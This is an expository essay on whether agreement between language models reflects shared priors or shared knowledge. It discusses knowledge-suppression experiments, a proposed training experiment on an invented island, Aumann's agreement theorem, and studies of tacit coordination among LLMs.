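An answer that depends on knowing a fact should change when the model loses access to that fact, while one that comes from a general tendency should stay much the same. Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tested this with models that imitated online communities, including Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and American conservatives and liberals. They gave some models only an instruction, such as to analyse events as a pro-Russian blogger, and fine-tuned others on what a community had written before a particular event.

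One such event was the massacre of civilians in Bucha, Ukraine, discovered after Russian troops withdrew in 2022. To suppress a model's knowledge of it, the researchers compared the model's activations on texts about Bucha with those on texts about related events, and used the difference to find the attention heads most closely associated with Bucha. They then almost completely removed these heads' contribution while the model was running. The model's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the massacre fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, while its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at 98%. When asked what had happened in Bucha in 2022, it described a town in Austria with a castle.

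Gerard and colleagues then gave the models short descriptions of the event that did not name it, such as a report that Western media were alleging crimes by Russian troops in a Ukrainian town. The researchers classified each response by how it treated the report. Russian bloggers, for example, often called such reports staged, while Ukrainian bloggers often pointed to physical evidence. They compared the mix of responses from each model with the mix from the real community, using a distance that is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common.

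| Model | Average distance from the community |
|---|---|
| Imitating the community, with its knowledge of the event intact | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on the community's posts, with the knowledge suppressed | 0.11 |
| Instructed to imitate the community, with the knowledge suppressed | 0.13 |
| Imitating the opposing community, with the knowledge suppressed | 0.30 |
| Not imitating any community, with the knowledge suppressed | 0.44 |

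Suppressing the models' knowledge of the event made little difference, so they did not need it to respond as the community had. They were also fairly consistent, since a model's five responses to the same prompt varied slightly less on average than a four-to-one split would.

Gerard and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general way of responding to uncertain news, not just surface mimicry. They expected mimicry to fail once the models' knowledge of the event was removed, especially in models that had only an instruction to follow. But an actor who had never heard of Bucha could still play a pro-Russian blogger reacting to a Western report of Russian war crimes. Similarly, the prompt told the model enough about the event, and the model still knew how such bloggers write about other events. The experiment shows that a stance can survive without knowledge of the event, but not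 whether the stance is more than mimicry. Gerard and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee they removed all of that knowledge.

Their experiment compared models with groups of people, but a researcher could use the same method to study agreement between two models. Suppose both models correctly say that Bucha is in Ukraine, and the researcher suppresses that knowledge in each. If the models then put Bucha in different countries, their earlier agreement depended on what they had learned about the town. If both put it in Austria, something else they share, perhaps a tendency to guess from how the name sounds, is enough to make them agree. But whatever led them both to Austria could not explain why they had earlier agreed on Ukraine.

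### A proposed experiment

None of these experiments changes the facts that the models learn about and then checks whether their agreement changes. Researchers can't change a real fact such as the capital of Mongolia, but they could change the facts about an invented place. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mention that separate training might change their conclusion. The experiment below is a proposal, and all its figures are invented.

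A researcher creates a simulated island with 1,000 towns and randomly assigns each town one of four main crops. She also creates a second version in which every town's crop is changed. Simulated visitors then write documents about the towns. She trains several models from scratch, each on documents about only one version, and never uses the same document for two models. She then asks each model what each town grows, and compares the answers of pairs trained on the same version with those of pairs trained on different versions.

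If models agree only because they share a lean, for example towards wheat, both kinds of pair should agree equally often. If they agree because they have learned about the island, the pairs that read about the same version should agree much more. Let $q$ be the share of towns whose crop both models have learned, and $r$ the share whose crop only one has learned. If only one has learned the crop, the other's guess will match its answer a quarter of the time, because the researcher assigned the crops at random. If neither has learned it, suppose that their guesses match with probability $g$, which will be high if they share a strong lean. The two rates of agreement are then

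$$A_{\text{same}} = q + \frac{r}{4} + (1-q-r)\,g, \qquad A_{\text{different}} = \frac{r}{4} + (1-q-r)\,g.$$

When both have learned the crop, models that read about different versions never agree, so $q$ is missing from the second formula. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{different}} = q.$$

The shared lean cancels out, and the difference is the share of towns for which both models have learned the answer. Suppose each model has learned 80% of the crops, independently of the other, so that $q$ is 0.64 and $r$ is 0.32. If $g$ is 0.5, models that read about the same version agree on 74% of the towns and models that read about different versions agree on 10%. If the models have learned nothing, both figures are 50%. This calculation assumes the models learn equally well from both versions.

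A model can learn what the documents say without knowing what the towns grow, because the documents may be wrong. The researcher could therefore vary how the visitors get their information. In one condition, each visitor goes to the towns and sometimes makes a mistake. In the other, only one visitor goes, and the rest rewrite her report in their own words, including her mistakes. Two models trained on separate documents would seldom make the same mistake in the first condition, but would agree on her mistakes in the second. Comparing the conditions would show how much agreement depends on the facts about the island and how much on a common source.

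Such training is feasible on a small scale. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training models with 3.5 million to about 3 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. It also points out that a model can appear to favor the truth when it is only reproducing the frequencies of answers in its training data. If half the solutions to a problem give the right answer and the other half are divided equally among five wrong ones, such a model will give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The researcher should therefore make one wrong crop as common as the right one for some towns, and test whether the models can use other information, such as which visitors are usually reliable, to choose between them.

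Leading models are too expensive to train this way, but a researcher could put new evidence in their prompts. Suppose two models agree that a footballer plays for a certain club. The researcher gives a report of his transfer to neither model, only the first, only the second, or both. If their agreement depends on a fixed habit, they will keep naming the old club in all four cases. If their answers follow the evidence, they will disagree when only one has read the report and agree on the new club when both have.

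A model that repeats whatever its prompt says would also pass this test, so the report should sometimes come from the club and sometimes from an obvious joke website. A model that is weighing evidence should change its answer much more often for the club's report. The researcher should also ask about something that follows from the transfer, such as the player's new home stadium, without mentioning the new club. She should also test well-known facts that a single page ought not to overturn. If both models name a different city as the capital of Mongolia because of one anonymous post, they are following the text without judging it.

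If both models name the new club after reading the report, we learn that the report caused them to agree, but not whether they previously knew where he played. Evidence can overcome a prior as well as an earlier belief, as example coin flips did when they reduced models' lean towards heads. The island experiment is better for separating priors from knowledge, because the researcher controls everything the models have read about the towns. However, small models trained on text about an invented island may learn differently from models trained on a large part of the internet. Fine-tuning larger models on invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false facts, would be a compromise, though models with similar pretraining would start with more tendencies in common.

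The table sets out what each test would show if agreement came only from a shared prior or only from shared knowledge.

| Test | Prediction of a shared prior | Prediction of shared knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions with no right answer | Models can agree more often than chance | Models agree no more often than chance | Agreement above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35 on random strings |
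| Apply the surprisingly popular rule | No gain over a majority vote | A gain if only a minority knows the answer, but none if all do | No reliable gain |
| Rotate the answer options | Errors follow the letter if the prior is a letter preference | Knowledge gaps stay with the question | After general ability, the largest pattern followed the letter, mainly because of one model |
| Predict success on questions that only one model gets right | Another model's activations work as well as its own | Its own activations work better for facts that only it has learned | A small advantage for its own activations on facts and none in mathematics |
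| Suppress knowledge of an event | Responses stay much the same | Responses that depend on the knowledge change | A community's stance survived, but recall of the event did not |
| Train models on separate documents about an invented island (proposed) | Agreement is the same whether or not the documents describe the same version | Agreement is higher when the documents describe the same version | Not yet run |
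| Give new evidence to one model or both (proposed) | Agreement on the old answer continues if the prior is a fixed habit | Agreement breaks when one model has good evidence and returns when both do | Not yet run |

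## Common priors, disagreement and common knowledge

Developers sometimes let models read and reply to one another's answers. If one model answers that a footballer has changed clubs and another answers that he hasn't, should either change its answer? In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about ideally rational people in this position.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann's agreement theorem concerns two people who start with the same prior, receive different information and update by Bayes's rule. If their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal.

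Suppose someone draws a card at random from four numbered 1 to 4, and Maya and Tom want to know whether it is a 1 or a 4. Maya learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Tom learns only whether it is the 4. Both know what kind of information the other gets. The card is the 1. Maya knows it is the 1 or the 2, so her credence that it is a 1 or a 4 is 1/2. Tom knows it is the 1, the 2 or the 3, so his credence is 1/3. They now announce their credences in turn.

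| Announcement | What it tells them both | Maya's credence afterwards | Tom's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya says 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this whatever the card was | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tom says 1/3 | The card is not the 4, or he would have said 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Maya says 1/2 again | The card is not the 3, or she would now have said 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Maya's credence never changes, but Tom learns something when she repeats it that he could not have learned the first time.

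Maya and Tom each knew the other's credence before anyone spoke. Maya knew the card was low, so she could infer that Tom's credence was 1/3, and Tom knew that hers would be 1/2 whatever the card was. But their credences were not common knowledge. For all Tom knew, the card was the 3, in which case Maya would have thought that it might be the 4 and that Tom might be certain. So Tom did not know that Maya knew his credence, which was enough to allow them to disagree.

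The general proof uses an average. Let $M$ be the set of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open, and let $A$ be the claim. Maya's private information divides $M$ into cells $C_1, C_2, \dots$, and if her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same number, $q_1$, in every cell. So

$$P(A \mid M) = \sum_i P(C_i \mid M)\,P(A \mid C_i) = q_1.$$

The same reasoning shows that $P(A \mid M)$ equals Tom's credence, $q_2$. They have the same prior $P$, so $q_1 = q_2$.

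People can agree in this way without having shared what they know. Suppose Maya sees one fair coin land, Tom sees another, and they wonder whether the two coins match. Each has a credence of 1/2 that they match, whatever they saw, so they already agree and learn nothing by telling each other their credences. If they had told each other how their coins landed, both would have been certain of the answer.

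The theorem also requires more common knowledge than it seems to. Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* gives examples in which all of Aumann's informal assumptions are true and people still agree to disagree, because the assumptions, such as that they have the same prior, are not common knowledge.

### Whether two models can disagree

Konigsberg argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to two instances of one model, even though they might seem to meet its conditions better than people do. The instances have the same weights, and in a debate each can read everything the other writes. Konigsberg's main reason is the sceptical view that language models have output distributions and not beliefs.

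He also has an argument that does not depend on that view. Maya and Tom disagree because each has seen something that the other hasn't, so Tom can learn about the card from Maya's credence. Two instances of a model that answer the same prompt differently have received the same information, and differ only because of sampling. Two different models differ because training has given them different functions from prompts to answers. Konigsberg calls both cases pseudo-disagreement, and holds that we can learn something about the models from them but nothing about the world.

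This seems right about debates in which a developer assigns one instance to defend a claim and another to attack it. If an instance argues for the existence of a seahorse emoji only because it was assigned that side, its argument may be worth reading, but its disagreement with its opponent isn't evidence of anything.

In other cases, a fact about a model can also be evidence about the world. Someone who sees a thermometer reading 18 degrees should become less confident that the temperature is 18 after seeing another in the same room reading 24, even though neither thermometer believes anything. A second model's answer can be evidence in the same way. Konigsberg himself accepts that wide disagreement among models can show that a question is difficult or badly specified.

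Different models may also have received different evidence. Suppose one company collected its training text before a footballer's transfer and another afterwards. Their models name different clubs for him because only the second was trained on reports of the transfer. The models differ both in what they have observed and in their functions, since the reports changed the second model's function. Konigsberg would count only the difference in functions. Even if training text is not evidence for a model, a person who knows when each company collected its text can infer from the disagreement that the player has probably moved.

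Konigsberg's argument is weakest for instances with different documents. Suppose a developer gives one instance the club's announcement of the transfer and another a programme from last season. The two instances have the same weights, so they start with the same training prior, but each has information the other lacks. Apart from the dispute about belief, this is very close to Maya and Tom's situation. Agents that search the web separately are often in the same position.

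Such instances may still fail to reason as the theorem requires. Konigsberg notes that a model can give inconsistent answers about whether a claim is true and whether its denial is false. To test the instances' reasoning, a researcher could give one Maya's information in a version of the card game, give another Tom's, and let them exchange only credences. An instance in Tom's position that understood what Maya's announcements revealed would stay at 1/3 after her first "1/2" and move to 1/2 after her second. An instance that simply moved its credence towards its partner's would start moving after the first. Both might end at 1/2, so the researcher would have to check when each one moved.

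### Where priors come from

If two ideal Bayesians have all the same evidence and still disagree, they must have different priors. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that different priors are hard to defend once people ask where they came from. For example, a woman who learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change her prior at random would probably want to change it back. Hanson notes that most intellectuals nevertheless think disagreement can be rational.

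Hanson makes this precise by imagining a person who does not yet know which prior she will have. She has a "pre-prior", $\tilde p_1$, that covers both what might happen in the world and which priors she and others might get. He requires that once she learns everyone's priors, her pre-prior gives each event $E$ the same probability as her own prior does:

$$\tilde p_1(E \mid p_1, p_2) = p_1(E).$$

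Here $p_1$ is her prior and $p_2$ is another person's. The right-hand side does not contain $p_2$, so once she knows her own prior, learning the other person's must not change her probability for $E$. She must therefore think that the way her own prior came about connected it with the facts, and that the other person's prior had no independent connection to them.

Suppose two sisters inherited different priors, one optimistic and the other pessimistic. If they agree that the shuffling of their genes had nothing to do with how the world would turn out, neither can think that her own prior is a better guide to the world than her sister's. They can rationally keep their different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from.

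Hanson's argument helps to separate differences that Konigsberg groups together. Two models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training are like the sisters. Those numbers had nothing to do with which emoji exist, so an ideal reasoner would have no reason to prefer one model's leaning to the other's. But there is good reason to trust a model trained on text from after a footballer's transfer over one trained only on earlier text about where he plays. In the standard Bayesian model, as Hanson describes it, differences in information explain every change in a person's beliefs. So if training resembles Bayesian updating at all, a training prior is partly a prior in Hanson's sense and partly information from the text.

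Sharing a prior does not make it trustworthy. If someone used the same probe to make the same random change in two people's brains, the two people would have a common prior and the same reason to reject it.

### Matching without communication

Suppose two people who cannot communicate each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and win a prize if they choose the same one. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people often converge on numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points.

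Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, distinguish three ways to arrive at a focal point. People can name whatever comes to mind, name what they expect to come to the other person's mind, or look for an option that is uniquely suited to matching, as the Eiffel Tower is for a meeting in Paris. The first way does not require thinking about the other person.

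A shared prior can make two models match often, even if neither has any information about the other. For example, they will often give the same answer if both tend to say Paris when asked for a city, or if both favour A when choosing a letter.

Aharon and colleagues tested how much of models' matching is of this kind by reusing questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options, such as five times of the week. Players picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as a partner. The score is the probability that two players choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. The table gives average scores for people and two families of models.

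| Questions and players | Picking | Guessing | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam: people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam: Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam: Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham: people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham: Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham: Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models often matched as well as people did, but they matched nearly as often when they had no reason to. Trying to match raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. One Nottingham question offered a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People's score on it rose from 1.46 to 4.33 because most of them chose money when they needed to match. The models most often chose chocolate, and scored 2.8 when they had no reason to match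 and 2.71 when they tried to.

More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B. It often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the order, but the prompt did not mention this, so the choice was more reasonable than it seems.

Ballestero and colleagues used open questions instead, asking 16 models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a positive number. Some had no reason to match, some earned a reward for matching a partner, and some earned one for giving a different answer.

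| Pair | No reason to match | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Average over all pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two copies of a model matched 58% of the time without trying to, almost twice as often as two people who were trying to match. Copies still matched 27% of the time when they were trying to differ. Many models reasoned that they should choose something obscure, but a copy that reasons the same way may choose the same obscure thing. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time when rewarded for differing.

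The reward did affect which answers the models gave. When asked for a positive number, they answered 1 only 5.8% of the time if they had no reason to match, and 78.8% of the time if they did. A fixed preference for certain numbers can't explain that change, but a shared prior might. Models trained on text about such games may have learned that 1 is the usual answer. They would then match because they respond to the word "match" in the same way, whoever their partner is.

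### Changing the partner

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether models take their partner into account by keeping the options the same and telling the models that they were playing against an identical copy. The models often discussed this in their written reasoning, but their answers hardly changed. Copies matched 1.7 percentage points more often when rewarded for matching, and 2 points less often when rewarded for differing.

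The small change when the models were trying to match is not a serious failing, because 1 may be the best choice whoever the partner is. The small change when they were trying to differ matters more, because an identical copy is the hardest partner to differ from. They could have done better, since copies gave the same answer only 12% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and then choose one at random.

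Changing the description of the partner can also alter a model's answers for other reasons. Aharon and colleagues told models that they and their partner were from Nottingham. On the question about times of the week, the models then nearly always chose Saturday night, and scored 4.74 when trying to match. But they scored 4.67 when the prompt put them in Nottingham and gave them no partner, so the mention of Nottingham seems to have been enough to make their answers match.

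In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues studied a game in which a bad assumption about the partner is costly. One player sees a cat or a dog. Her partner, behind a wall, earns them 10 points by naming the animal correctly and loses them 10 by naming it wrongly. She can signal with a light for free, but they have never agreed what the light means. She can also pay 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a score of 5 if the partner then names the animal he sees. If she expects him to read the light correctly with probability $p$, and he is sure to guess, signalling is better only if

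$$10p - 10(1-p) > 5,$$

that is, if $p$ is above 3/4.

Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each treated its own convention as the natural one, although Gemini had noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either. When Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing with an identical instance, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information about the animal.

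So GPT-5.2's choices depended on what it read about its partner, but they changed for the worse. A model's choices show that it takes its partner into account only if they change to suit what that partner is likely to do. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) varied what each player knew about the other. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon had to choose the same word from "scalpel", "fabric", "stitches" and "bicycle". If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" is the natural choice, because it suits both. If the tailor knows that her partner is a surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about her, she should expect him to say "scalpel" and say it too. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues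 expected both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession. The words are the same in all three cases, so a fixed preference for one of them can't produce all three answers.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's profession, it had trouble unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of the games in which one player knew more than the other. Usually, the player who knew more did not account for how little the other knew.

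Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have made the intended answers easier for it to find, and each model played only against a copy of itself. Still, Gemini's choices changed appropriately with what the other player knew, which is much better evidence that it took its partner into account than a high rate of matching would be.

### What is public between two parties

Two people can each know what the other knows and still lack common knowledge. *Common knowledge and its limits* (Nagel, 2024) describes two prisoners in separate wings who each find a blueprint in the library. It shows that the locks will open if someone presses a button in each wing at noon on Sunday, but anyone who presses alone will suffer. Neither prisoner has reason to expect the other to press. Suppose each then secretly sees footage of the other reading the blueprint. Each now knows that the other knows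 about the locks, but may still worry that the other doesn't realise they were seen. A telephone call would let them plan the escape easily.

Psychologists have tested whether people are sensitive to this difference. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people imagined being hunters who could hunt large game together or small game alone. They were more likely to choose the joint hunt when a public smoke signal announced the large game than when the news had passed between the hunters in a series of private messages.

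People might respond to public signals without thinking about what anyone knows, so De Freitas and colleagues asked people what they thought others knew. In one study, people watched cartoons in which two guards, Edward and Sally, saw a student spill coffee. In one version, neither guard could see the other. In others, each secretly saw the other watching, or later learned from security footage that the other had seen them watching. In the public version, they stood in the open and saw each other see the spill.

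After each cartoon, people judged whether Edward would be justified in an 18-level thought of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realises...". Nobody can follow such a sentence, but 89.5% of people thought it justified in the public version, compared with 17.5% when neither guard could see the other. Even when the guards could not see each other, people were mistakenly 30% to 36% confident that Edward had thoughts about what Sally knew of his own knowledge.

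A researcher could adapt this design for language models. Suppose two agents can each repair a website alone for 4 points, or repair a database together for 10 points each. An agent that starts on the database alone gets nothing, so choosing it is worthwhile only if the agent thinks its partner is more than 40% likely to choose it too. The agents learn from a notice that the database can be repaired today. In one condition, each agent receives the notice privately. In a second, each also sees a log showing that the other has opened the notice, but has no evidence that the other has seen a similar log. In a third, the notice appears in a shared channel where each sees the other acknowledge it.

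If the agents only share a tendency to choose one repair, they should choose it equally often in all three conditions. If they respond to what is public between them, they should choose the database most often when the notice is in the shared channel. The researcher should count how often they choose the database rather than how often they match, because two copies could match perfectly by always choosing the website. She should also include a channel that looks shared but the partner can't read. An agent that knew this and still chose the database there would be responding to the channel's appearance rather than to what its partner knows.

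Passing this test would not prove that the agents had common knowledge in the strict sense. Lederman doubts that people's behaviour proves it either. He discusses two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by a messenger, who might not get through. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one cannot be sure it arrived, so they never reach common knowledge. But it would be absurd for them to tell their king that seventeen messages had not been enough. Lederman thinks simpler and more familiar states of mind explain why people act together. If he is right, an agent could reasonably choose the database just because it was confident its partner would too.

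Nagel thinks common knowledge is real but not an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. On her account, people come to know something together by signalling to each other, as when one person speaks and the other shows that she accepts or doubts what he says. Two agents that discuss a claim and can challenge each other at least exchange such signals, unlike two instances in separate conversations.
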